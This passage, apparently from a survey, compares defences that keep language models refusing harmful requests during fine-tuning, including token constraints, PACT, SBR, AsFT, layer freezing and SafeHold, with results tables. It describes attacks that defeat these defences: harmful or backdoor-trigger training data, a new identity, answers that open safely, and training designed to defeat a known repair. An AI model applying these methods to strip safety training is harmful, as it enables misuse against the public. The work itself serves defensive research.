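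$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

At the start $r_t = 1$ and $w_t = 1$, so training proceeds as usual. The weight falls as a token becomes more probable than it was originally, at a rate set by $\beta_t$. The researchers used $\beta = 0.5$ for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable, its weight is 0.48 if it is the first token, 0.02 if it is one of the next four, and 0.89 if it comes later. A compliant opening whose tokens began at one in a million therefore has almost no chance of becoming likely, while the later tokens can adapt to the customer's task.

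Qi and colleagues also tried applying the constraint with equal strength at every position, which gives the most direct comparison between a concentrated and a spread-out constraint. All results below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The hidden-trigger attack teaches the model to comply only when a secret phrase appears.

| Constraint | Attack success, harmful examples | Attack success, hidden trigger | Mathematics accuracy | Summarisation score |
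|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 90.9% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Concentrated on the first five tokens | 4.6% | 10.9% | 37.4% | 50.1% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ everywhere | 86.2% | 74.4% | 39.4% | 51.7% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ everywhere | 7.2% | 24.3% | 34.8% | 49.8% |
| $\beta = 2$ everywhere | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 42.5% |

A strong constraint everywhere gives the best protection but leaves the model almost unable to do mathematics, though it scored 25.5% before fine-tuning. Concentrating the constraint improves results by 2.6 points on the first attack, 13.4 on the second and 2.6 in mathematics compared with the moderate uniform setting. This is a real improvement, though smaller than the comparison with $\beta = 2$ suggests.

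Part of the benefit comes from the learning-rate schedule. The constraint has no effect until the model has moved from its starting point, so large early steps can break refusal first. The researchers therefore used a warm-up of ten steps. This cut the constrained model's attack success rate from 29.1% to 4.6% after training on harmful examples, and from 69.6% to 8.1% after training that taught it to see itself as absolutely obedient. After training on a harmless summarisation dataset, the rate was 23.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, 3.8% with only the warm-up added, and 3.2% with both the warm-up and the constraint. A provider worried mainly about accidental damage could therefore get most of the protection from the warm-up alone.

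The method did less well when other researchers tested it. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers 13% of the time after training with the method on wholly harmful data, which is weaker than the original result but still respectable. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct the rate was 64%. When 5% of a mathematics dataset was harmful, the rate reached 97%, slightly worse than with no defence, and the model solved only 12% of the mathematics problems, compared with 33% after ordinary fine-tuning. The retest lists the first token's strength as 0.2, where Qi and colleagues used 0.5. The researchers suspect that the strengths need tuning for each model, but Qi and colleagues gave no procedure for doing so.

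Fixing the count at five tokens also leaves a gap. If the harmful answers in the customer's data all begin with a safe-sounding sentence, the constraint protects that sentence and barely constrains the rest. In the retest, 94% of answers were unsafe with such data, compared with 95% without any defence and 22% with STAR-DSS.

### PACT: choosing tokens by vocabulary

Later methods select the protected tokens differently. SafeHold applies a KL penalty at the first answer position and combines it with full refusals. PACT, published in March 2026 by researchers at Case Western Reserve University, protects certain words wherever they occur.

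*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* finds those words by comparing an aligned model with its base model. The aligned model answers harmful prompts, and at each position the researchers record how much more probable each next token is under the aligned model than under the base model. They average these differences for each token and keep the 50 tokens with the highest averages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "but", "assistant" and a comma. Raising the scores of all 50 during generation cut the rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens had almost no effect. Banning the 50 tokens raised the rate only from 33.5% to 41.5%, so the model had other ways to avoid a harmful answer.

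PACT adds to the customer's loss a KL penalty on these tokens, with a weight of 3. The tokens with the largest differences count most, because the trainer multiplies the reference model's probabilities by those differences and rescales them to sum to one. This means the target isn't quite the original model's distribution. If two safety tokens were equally probable but one had three times the other's difference, their target probabilities would be 75% and 25%. The penalty therefore starts above zero and pushes the model towards its most typical refusal words, which may be why some PACT models refused more after fine-tuning than before.

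If the trainer rescales the trained model's probabilities over the 50 tokens as well as the original model's, the penalty depends only on how probable the tokens are relative to each other, so all 50 could become a hundred times less probable without increasing it. This doesn't seem to have happened, since the tokens' measured raw scores stayed much closer to the original model's than under ordinary fine-tuning.

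PACT's other component addresses the reference model's tendency to continue an answer that has already turned harmful. The trainer runs the reference model twice, once on the full example and once without the customer's prompt, and mixes the two predictions. The no-prompt share rises when the trained model spreads its probability over more of the safety tokens than the no-prompt reference does, a sign that the trained model no longer clearly favors a refusal. By the published formula, this share is always between 0.27 and 0.73 at the start of an answer and declines later, so the mix includes some of the no-prompt prediction even when the data is harmless.

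The main tests used 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Llama-Guard-3-8B judged attack success on HarmBench. "Constrained" refers to the first-token method of Qi and colleagues.

| Model and task | Attack success: ordinary / constrained / PACT | Task accuracy: ordinary / constrained / PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 94.5% / 80.0% / 29.5% | 81.7% / 56.0% / 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentiment | 95.0% / 45.5% / 20.5% | 95.9% / 92.3% / 92.8% |
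| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 95.0% / 45.5% / 13.5% | 89.9% / 89.3% / 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 87.0% / 78.5% / 0.0% | 75.6% / 77.6% / 75.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 77.0% / 34.5% / 4.0% | 46.4% / 43.7% / 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 86.0% / 42.5% / 14.5% | 75.7% / 78.6% / 79.8% |

PACT had the lower attack success rate in every row, and on Qwen2.5-7B it avoided the large loss in mathematics. The constrained method also did poorly in the STAR-DSS retest, so its early success on Llama-2 and the first Gemma models evidently does not carry over without adjustment.

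The ablation gives less support to the idea in the paper's title. On the news-topic task, it started with KL over the whole vocabulary and added one component at a time.

| Penalty | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 73.0% | 36.7% | 89.3% |
| Only the 50 safety tokens | 69.0% | 25.9% | 88.5% |
| Plus weights for each token | 51.5% | 18.9% | 89.2% |
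| Plus the no-prompt reference | 10.5% | 6.7% | 88.7% |
| Plus a decline at later positions | 13.5% | 5.8% | 89.1% |

Restricting the penalty to 50 tokens lowered attack success by only 4 points on HarmBench and 11 on StrongREJECT. The weights lowered it by another 17.5 and 7 points, and the no-prompt reference by another 41 and 12. PACT did not combine that reference with KL over the whole vocabulary, so selecting tokens may be unnecessary. Selection also did not help the model learn this task, since accuracy was no lower with the penalty on every token. It may be more useful on tasks that require a larger change in behaviour, such as OpSwap, but PACT has no results on such a task.

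In the same setting, concentrating the constraint on early positions looks better than whole-vocabulary KL. Both methods had an accuracy of 89.3%, but the HarmBench rate was 45.5% with the early-position constraint and 73.0% with whole-vocabulary KL. Both may have been tuned less carefully than PACT.

PACT can reduce task accuracy even for honest customers. When the news-topic data contained nothing harmful, ordinary fine-tuning raised the HarmBench rate only from 7.0% to 8.0%. With PACT the rate was 6.0%, but task accuracy was 88.6% instead of 90.9%.

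## Anchoring hidden states instead of outputs

A provider that runs the fine-tuning can anchor refusal in the hidden states that lead to the model's output probabilities, or restrict changes to the weights, instead of anchoring the probabilities themselves with a KL penalty. None of these methods protects released weights. The best place for an anchor depends on what fine-tuning damages. Models that have stopped refusing can usually still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so the anchor has to protect the step from recognising harm to refusing it. In the published tests, anchoring the last hidden state before the output worked far better than anchoring earlier ones, and freezing whole layers failed once the training data contained more than a few harmful examples.

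### Recognising harm without refusing it

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what harmful fine-tuning destroys before designing their defence, SafeHold. They trained three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then fitted a probe at every layer to separate harmful from harmless cybersecurity requests, using the hidden state at the last prompt token.

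Tian and colleagues measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 means no separation, 1 perfect separation). In the late layers, AUC stayed above 0.97 for all three models, although the fine-tuned models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a separate test. The researchers fitted new probes to each fine-tuned model, so the result shows that the information is still present, but not that the original refusal mechanism can still use it.

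Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fitted linear probes for harmfulness to eight aligned chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points. The probes' AUC at the last token of the request was at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

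The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template (the fixed markers between the request and the answer), where the model computes the first word of its answer. Cao and colleagues divided the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores by the spread of the scores. Where refusal had weakened, this ratio fell to a median of 38% of its original value, compared with 87% where refusal had held. With its original cut-off, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this position, but at most 3% at the end of the request.

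AUC does not reflect this kind of shift. Suppose two harmful requests score 8 and 9, two harmless ones score 1 and 2, and the cut-off is 5. If the harmful scores drop to 3 and 4, the AUC is still 1, but both harmful requests now fall below the cut-off and go undetected.

The more compliance had risen, the less separation remained (a rank correlation of −0.87), and the requests that a model answered had shifted furthest towards the harmless side. Cao and colleagues do not claim that this shift causes the loss of refusal. Training on any answers somewhat alters the hidden states at this position, where even a probe for the length of the request got worse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also finds that harmless fine-tuning preserves the internal representation of safety, and places the damage in late MLP modules, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Cao and colleagues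 also measured the largest loss in MLP outputs, but in five of their eight models the shift was already visible halfway through the network.

If a model still recognises harm after fine-tuning, that is only weak evidence that any of its safety training survived. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), probes on three base models with no alignment training reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for their aligned versions. Most of the ability to recognise harm evidently comes from pre-training. An anchor that preserved only this ability would add little protection, because fine-tuning hardly threatens it.

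### Why limits on distance can fail

Many different weight settings can produce the same behaviour. If a behaviour depends only on the sum of two weights, a defence has to fix the sum, because if it fixes only one weight, training can change the other. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to defences that limit changes inside the model, and supports it with three tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

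They first trained the model on harmful examples with a penalty on the distance between its weights and the original ones. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, but the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. Ordinary training on a sentiment task moved the weights by more than 2, so distance alone does not distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one.

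A similar penalty on the hidden states of all layers also failed. The hidden states' average drift was about 35 at both step 120 and step 480, but harmful answers rose from 12% to 59% between those steps. Lu and colleagues also confined the weight changes to a small, randomly chosen subspace. Training still removed refusal in all eight trials, and the eight changes were almost perpendicular to one another. A defence that blocks a few known harmful directions would therefore leave many others unblocked.

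Each distance test used only one penalty strength. The results show that moderate limits on distance do not reliably protect refusal, but a strong enough penalty would preserve it by preventing the model from changing at all.

### SBR's anchor near the output

Lu and colleagues instead anchor a point that every answer has to pass through. A language model turns its final hidden state $h$ into a score for each possible next token $t$:

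$$\text{score}(t) = h^\top w_t$$

Here $w_t$ is a fixed vector for the token $t$, so training the earlier layers can make a compliant opening more likely only by changing the hidden state $h$. If $h$ moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the log-odds between two tokens $s$ and $t$ change by at most $\varepsilon\|w_s - w_t\|$. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the two token vectors are a distance of 1 apart, the odds change by a factor of at most 1.65.

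Their method, safety bottleneck regularization (SBR), works as follows:

1. Before the customer's training, the provider runs the aligned model on a few harmful prompts and stores the final hidden state at the last token of each.
2. At every training step, the provider runs the current model on the same prompts and measures how far those states have moved.
3. The trainer adds the average squared distance to the customer's loss.

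The combined loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{CE}}(\theta;\ D_{\text{customer}}) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big\|h_\theta(x_i) - h_{\theta_0}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_K$ are the anchor prompts and $\theta_0$ is the original aligned model. By default, $K = 8$ and $\lambda = 50$.

If the fine-tuned model's hidden state exactly matched the original's, it would give the same probabilities for the first answer token on the anchor prompts, so SBR is similar to a KL penalty at that position. The main difference is that squared distance penalizes every change in the hidden state, even one that hardly affects the probabilities.

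The bottleneck argument guarantees less than the paper suggests. SBR does not anchor the final hidden states for answer tokens after the first, or for other harmful prompts, so protection in those cases depends on how well the effect generalises.

The method generalised well in the tests. The table shows averages over four tasks: sentiment, news topics, grade-school mathematics and general instructions. One-tenth of the training examples were harmful, and a moderation model judged the answers to 1,000 unseen harmful prompts. Lisa alternates between safety training and the customer's task while limiting how far the weights move.

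| Method | Harmful answers | Average task score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.70% | 78.07 | 82.8% |
| Vaccine | 62.53% | 73.34 | 75.1% |
| Booster | 62.33% | 73.66 | 76.2% |
| Lisa | 52.45% | 73.50 | 72.2% |
| First-token constraint of Qi and colleagues | 25.10% | 76.04 | 88.0% |
| SBR | 5.68% | 78.17 | 82.6% |

SBR kept harmful answers rare with almost no loss in task performance. Lu and colleagues suggest that constraints on output probabilities interfere with learning, which fits the results on three of the four tasks. In mathematics, however, the first-token constraint did better than both SBR and ordinary fine-tuning.

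Vaccine and Booster are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they prepare the model before the customer's training and do nothing during it, whereas SBR stays in the loss throughout. SBR remained effective when Lu and colleagues extended training from 20 to 50 epochs, while the rival methods in that test gave harmful answers more than 30% of the time within ten epochs.

### Where the anchor acts, and how many prompts it needs

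The most informative ablation moves the same anchor to other layers of Llama-3.1-8B. With the anchor at layer 2, 76.8% of answers were harmful, compared with 55.9% at layer 30 and 5.8% at layer 32, the last layer. Leaving just the last two layers unconstrained was enough to undo most of the anchor's effect, as expected from the redundancy argument.

The number of anchor prompts hardly matters. A single prompt cut harmful answers from 67.8% to about 6%. Using eight increased training time by only 7%. Raising $\lambda$ to 200 lowered accuracy on the sentiment task from 94.6% to 92.9%, with little gain in safety over the default.

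Lu and colleagues argue that a single prompt works because harmful requests cluster together in the aligned model. The final hidden states of harmful requests lay at an average distance of 2.5 from one anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless requests. But the harmless requests all came from the sentiment dataset and looked nothing like harmful ones, so the distances give little evidence about harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Measuring harmful answers and task accuracy would not show whether the model refuses such questions too often.

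*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the refusal direction drifts during ordinary instruction training, most sharply in the first epoch. Its method, ProCon, anchors hidden states more narrowly, penalising changes only along the original refusal direction, but at every layer and on the customer's own training examples. A weak penalty reduced the loss of safety without hurting task performance, while a strong one protected refusal better but limited learning. The improved version therefore applies a strong penalty early, then returns to ordinary training. It also adds about 1,000 safety examples. SBR needs far fewer safety prompts, but the provider must keep its anchor on until training ends.

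### Harder tests of SBR

Lu and colleagues report no adaptive attack in which the attacker knows the anchor prompts and chooses training data to work around them. Their closest test uses a hidden trigger, like the one Qi and colleagues used. A model could learn to obey the trigger while still behaving perfectly on anchor prompts without it. When the trigger was present, the SBR model gave harmful answers only 4.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. This result is encouraging, but the attacker did not tailor the data to SBR.

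SBR did much worse in a test by Tian and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own method. They trained five models on only harmful data, with a learning rate 20 times that of the original tests, and measured compliance with requests for harmful code. The average attack success rate was 73.06% with SBR and 95.08% without a defence.

The original models already complied with 52.03% of these requests, and SBR can only preserve a model's original behaviour. It prevented about half of the increase above that level. On one of the three test sets, attack success ranged from 41% on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 97% on Mistral-7B, where SBR gave no protection. The data, learning rate, models and test prompts all differed from those in *Safety Anchor*, so it is unclear which difference caused the weaker result. Still, an average of 5.68% is not a safe estimate of how SBR performs in general.

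### AsFT: restricting the direction of weight changes

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) constrains the weights and leaves the hidden states free. It defines the alignment direction as the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its base model. In the paper's experiments, models stayed safe when their weights were moved a fair distance along this direction, but soon became unsafe when the weights were moved in a direction learned from harmful data. The weights could move about 13 times as far along the alignment direction before safety was lost in Llama-2, and 67 times as far in Gemma-2.

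AsFT therefore penalises the part of the weight change that is perpendicular to the alignment direction:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\Delta W_{\perp}\|^2$$

If the alignment direction is $(1, 0)$ and training changes the weights by $(3, 4)$, the penalty is $16\lambda$, because the movement of 3 along the alignment direction adds nothing to the penalty.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B with 1,000 training examples, of which 10% were harmful.

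| Task | Harmful answers, ordinary → AsFT | Task score, ordinary → AsFT |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 48.0% → 6.0% | 94.5 → 93.3 |
| News topics | 17.6% → 4.0% | 84.3 → 84.3 |
| Mathematics | 56.0% → 14.4% | 23.8 → 26.0 |
| General instructions | 20.4% → 3.2% | 49.8 → 58.9 |
| Average | 35.5% → 6.9% | 63.1 → 65.6 |

On Llama-3-8B, which was tested only on news topics, the share of harmful answers fell from 73.6% to 15.2%. These figures cannot be ranked against SBR's because the models and training settings differ, and the undefended Llama-2 model was much less harmful.

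It is also uncertain how much the alignment direction itself contributes. A random change in a space with a million dimensions has, on average, only a millionth of its squared length along any one direction. If the alignment direction is a single direction, penalising everything perpendicular to it is therefore almost the same as penalising total distance from the original weights. In the ablation, penalising movement along the alignment direction did not reduce harmful answers, but the same result would be expected for almost any single direction. A comparison with an equally strong penalty on total distance would show whether the choice of direction matters, but the published ablation does not include one.

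*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that training which initially avoids safety-critical directions can still curve into them, with the damage growing as the fourth power of training time. This warning applies most directly to methods that only correct the direction of each step. AsFT penalises the total change so far, so it would register some of this drift, but Yang and colleagues trained for only ten epochs.

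### Freezing layers

Freezing layers is a stricter limit on the weights. An earlier method, SPPFT, identifies a block of layers that seem responsible for the model's safe behavior and prevents fine-tuning from changing them. It was tested with ordinary instruction data and hidden triggers. Lee and colleagues tested freezing against attackers who train on harmful examples and know which layers are frozen.

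Lee and colleagues first looked for the depth at which refusal could be recovered. They ran the original and the attacked model on the same text and replaced the attacked model's hidden state at one layer with the original's. Replacing the state at an early layer had little effect, but from a certain depth onward, around layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, refusal returned abruptly. This suggested freezing every layer up to that depth, so they froze those layers and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples.

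| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal after attack, with freezing | Unsafe answers, no freezing → freezing | Recovery layer, no freezing → freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% → 89–92% | 15 → 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% → 53–74% | 15 → 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% → 49–72% | 15–18 → 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% → 23–63% | 19 → 22–23 |
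| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% → 65–84% | 31 → 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% → 70–86% | 36–40 → 43 |

The ranges cover three training seeds. Before the attack, all six models refused more than 90% of the test requests. Afterwards, all six had almost stopped refusing, with or without the freeze. With the freeze, training could change only the layers above the frozen ones, and this was enough to remove refusal. On four other models, freezing the blocks that SPPFT's developers had published left refusal at 19% or less.

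The collapse in refusal overstates the harm somewhat. The refusal measure detects standard phrases, while a separate classifier labels answers as safe or unsafe. The classifier's figures fell on every model. With freezing, 30% of answers contained no standard refusal but were still safe, compared with 7% without freezing. Some of these answers only repeated the request and described it as illegal.

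Freezing also works against very small amounts of harmful data. With five harmful examples, the frozen Llama model still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, but with 25 the protection was gone. When 5% of a 100-example dataset was harmful, the refusal rate stayed between 74% and 92% and the model still learned its task. When 15% was harmful, the rate fell to between 8% and 14%. A provider could use freezing against accidental contamination, but an attacker can get around it by including more harmful examples.

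The same study shows why the lack of an adaptive test of SBR matters. Lee and colleagues restored refusal to between 76% and 100% on four attacked models by removing the two largest components of the weight change. When an attacker anticipated this repair while training a Llama model, the repair restored no refusal.

### What the provider has to control

SBR, AsFT and freezing all require the provider to run the customer's training. With SBR, the provider computes the anchor loss at every step, and with freezing, it blocks updates to the chosen layers. AsFT needs the weights of both the aligned model and its base model. A variant that doesn't need the base model finds a harmful direction from harmful data instead. On the news task with 1,000 examples, training with this variant led to harmful answers 9.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for standard AsFT.

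An attacker who holds the weights can train without these constraints, just as they can remove a KL penalty. In the test with five harmful examples, Llama's refusal rate fell to between 0% and 5% when nothing was frozen. SBR's 50-epoch result does not cover training without the anchor, because the anchor was active throughout.

A provider that keeps the weights can also use the model's surviving recognition of harm. Cao and colleagues suggest that a monitor reading the end of each request could keep working after harmless fine-tuning. After harmful fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues often had to reset a probe's cut-off, and this only partly restored its accuracy.

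## SafeHold: the first token and the whole refusal

SafeHold applies a KL penalty and a refusal loss while a provider fine-tunes a model on a customer's data. Tian and colleagues published it in November 2026 as a defence for models that write code. The KL penalty anchors only the first token of the answer, while the refusal loss covers every token of a refusal. After harmful fine-tuning, attack success averaged 23% with both terms, 43% with the refusal loss alone and 72% with the anchor alone. The anchor probably helps when added to the refusal loss, but it is a poor substitute for it.

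### Refusals that begin and then fail

Qi and colleagues constrained the first five tokens most strongly because ordinary refusal depends on how an answer opens. But after fine-tuning, a model can still open with a refusal and then produce harmful content. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 harmful examples about cyberattacks, then gave it 110 harmful requests. They grouped the requests by the probability that the model would start by refusing, and counted the answers that began with a refusal but went on to harmful content.

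| Initial refusal probability | Requests | Refusal followed by harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 (90.0%) |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 (76.5%) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 (68.8%) |

Anyone who checked only the opening would have concluded that this model still refused most requests.

Suppose the original model opens with a refusal 98% of the time when someone asks it for malware, and the fine-tuned model does so 95% of the time. After "I'm sorry, but", the fine-tuned model continues with "I can't" 30% of the time and "here is the code" 70% of the time, so it completes a refusal in at most 0.95 × 0.3 = 28.5% of its answers. A KL penalty on the first token barely detects this problem, because the divergence there is only 0.016 nats. A refusal loss on the later words detects it, because a probability of 0.3 for "I can't" adds 1.20 nats to the loss.

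Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, had found a similar weakness in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned it on ten examples, either harmful requests with compliant answers or conversations that gave the model a new identity. They then supplied the start of a refusal and let the model finish. With 50 tokens of refusal supplied, the model still gave unsafe answers about half as often as with none. The new identity did more damage than the harmful examples, and a system prompt urging safe behaviour helped only a little.

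*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) argues that models struggle to refuse later in an answer because, in the safe answers they are trained on, words of refusal nearly always come within the first few tokens. It proposes training models to refuse at any point in an answer. SafeHold has the narrower aim of making the model finish a refusal it has begun.

How often refusals fail midway depends on the fine-tuning data. SafeHold's main tests use general harmful examples instead of cyberattack examples, and fine-tuning on these mostly stopped refusals from starting. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probability of a refusal opening fell from 0.86 to 0.05, measured on a different set of requests. Midway failure, which motivated the second term, is therefore probably not the main failure in the tests of the full method.

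### Two terms on eight prompts

The general examples also did more damage than either of two cyberattack datasets on all three sets of harmful coding requests. A provider therefore cannot judge the risk to code safety from the subject of a customer's data. SafeHold uses the same safety data for every customer. The data consists of eight harmful prompts, picked at random from the first 30 in AdvBench, and one two-sentence refusal used for all eight.

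The combined loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{CE}}(\theta;\ D_{\text{customer}}) + \lambda\,L_{\text{anchor}}(\theta) + \lambda_r\,L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta)$$

with

$$L_{\text{anchor}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{8K}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \log \pi_\theta(\rho_t \mid x_i, \rho_{<t})$$

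Here $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)$ is the model's distribution over its whole vocabulary for the first answer token to safety prompt $x_i$, $\theta_0$ is the original model, and $\rho$ is the refusal, which has $K$ tokens. The default weights are $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\lambda_r = 1$. Training works as follows:

1. Before the customer's training begins, the provider runs the original model on the eight prompts and stores its distribution for the first answer token.
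2. At each step, the trainer computes the ordinary loss on one of the customer's examples.
3. It runs the current model once on the eight prompts with the refusal attached, and computes both safety terms from that single pass.
4. It adds the three losses and updates the LoRA matrices.

Both terms act on the first token. The anchor preserves the original model's mix of openings, while the refusal loss favours the opening of the provider's text. On one request, Llama-3.1-8B originally started its refusal with "I can't", but after training with SafeHold it started with the provider's wording, "I'm sorry, but".

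Eight prompts are very few, although Lu and colleagues needed only one for their hidden-state anchor. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report that a single safety example can fully restore refusal in a model that has lost it, however many harmful examples caused the loss. They attribute this to the low rank of the safety gradient, meaning that the correction lies along only a few directions in the weights. SafeHold's task is harder because the customer's examples work against refusal at every training step.

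The refusal loss also doesn't train the model to stop after the refusal, because the target text has no end-of-answer marker. A model could reproduce both sentences of the target exactly and then comply with the request.

### Results on five models

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples. Each run lasted two epochs, or 600 updates. They measured attack success on 591 requests for harmful code, and a DeepSeek model judged the answers. An answer that began with a refusal and then turned harmful counted as a successful attack, and an unusable answer counted as a failed one.

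The table gives averages over the five models. Coding accuracy is the share of HumanEval's 164 programming problems that a model solved on its first attempt. Buffer-and-Reinforce limits harmful updates during the customer's training and adds a separately trained refusal module afterward.

| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.03% | 4.34% | 41.95% |
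| Fine-tuned, no defence | 95.08% | 58.95% | 38.17% |
| Lisa | 47.37% | 10.76% | 34.76% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 49.82% | 5.46% | 33.42% |
| SafeHold | 23.05% | 2.73% | 48.41% |

SafeHold lowers attack success by 72.03 percentage points compared with no defence. This leaves attack success 29 points lower than for the original models, which already answered about half of these requests. Part of the reduction therefore comes from new safety training. A provider would welcome that, but it means the 72.03-point figure overstates how well SafeHold preserves existing refusal.

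The over-refusal rate of 2.73% is also below the original models' 4.34%. The original models are a better baseline here than the undefended models, which answered 95% of harmful requests yet refused 59% of harmless ones. Tian and colleagues do not explain why, so the undefended figure is hard to interpret.

With SafeHold, coding accuracy was 10.24 points higher than after undefended fine-tuning and 6.46 points higher than in the original models. On Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 37.2% to 50.0%. The training data contained harmful answers and refusals, which are unlikely to improve coding ability. A change in how the models format their answers is a more likely cause, although no experiment tests this. The result is still decent evidence that SafeHold does not damage coding ability.

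These tests don't measure how well a model learns a legitimate new task with both terms switched on, because every customer dataset was entirely harmful. Kaczér and colleagues found that KL penalties prevented models from learning altered algebra. An anchor on one token of eight harmful prompts should interfere less, but that needs testing.

A second epoch of training reduced average attack success from 36.33% to 23.05% and over-refusal from 10.52% to 2.73%. Longer training also applies the provider's two terms over more updates. Two checkpoints don't show whether the trend would continue over a longer run.

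Measurements of the models' internal activity add little. Among neurons that Tian and colleagues had linked to recognising harm, 44% to 55% became less active after undefended fine-tuning, about the share a random shift would produce. The probability that a response opens with a refusal is more informative. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SafeHold brought this probability back to 0.59, still below the original 0.86. The defended model nevertheless answered fewer harmful requests than the original.

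### What the anchor adds

The ablation trains each model in four ways, with the same eight prompts and random seed. The figures for each model are attack success rates averaged over the three sets of requests, calculated from the published results.

| Model | No defence | Anchor alone | Anchor and first refusal token | Refusal loss alone | Both complete terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 95.8% | 28.5% | 79.2% | 41.0% | 14.6% |
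| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8% | 76.7% | 51.4% | 33.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 95.4% | 41.0% | 22.1% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 97.3% | 63.8% | 80.6% | 57.5% | 34.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.0% | 95.2% | 56.1% | 63.0% | 39.2% |
| **Average attack success** | 95.1% | 71.9% | 61.7% | 43.3% | 23.1% |
| **Average over-refusal** | 59.0% | 13.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| **Average coding accuracy** | 38.2% | 36.7% | 41.7% | 40.7% | 48.4% |

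The last two columns isolate the anchor's contribution. Adding the anchor to the refusal loss lowers attack success by an average of 20.3 points, with reductions of 11.9 to 26.4 points on individual models. It also halves over-refusal and raises coding accuracy by 7.7 points. The refusal loss has a larger effect on attack success, lowering it by 48.9 points when added to the anchor.

On its own, the anchor protects Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fairly well but does nothing for Llama-3.2-3B or Mistral-7B. Yet adding it to the refusal loss lowers attack success on those two models by 11.9 and 23.7 points, respectively. Perhaps the anchor can stabilize the opening of a refusal when the refusal loss preserves it, but cannot preserve that opening alone.

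Adding training on only the first refusal token to the anchor made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B much less safe. The choice of token may explain this. The provider's refusal starts with "I'm", which Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer splits after "I", and an answer that starts with "I" can just as easily continue with an offer to help. One such token is not enough, but it is still unclear how many the provider needs to train. Training on the first five would have been a useful test, given the constraint that Qi and colleagues used.

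### Why a stronger anchor does not reliably help

A provider might hope to replace the refusal loss with a heavier anchor. Tian and colleagues tried three weights with the refusal loss switched off:

| Model | $\lambda = 0.6$ | $\lambda = 1.5$ | $\lambda = 3.0$ | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.5% | 22.7% | 33.9% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 47.2% | 92.4% | 16.4% |
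| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.4% | 93.3% | 79.6% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 63.8% | 71.6% | 70.7% | 34.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.2% | 69.5% | 96.4% | 39.2% |

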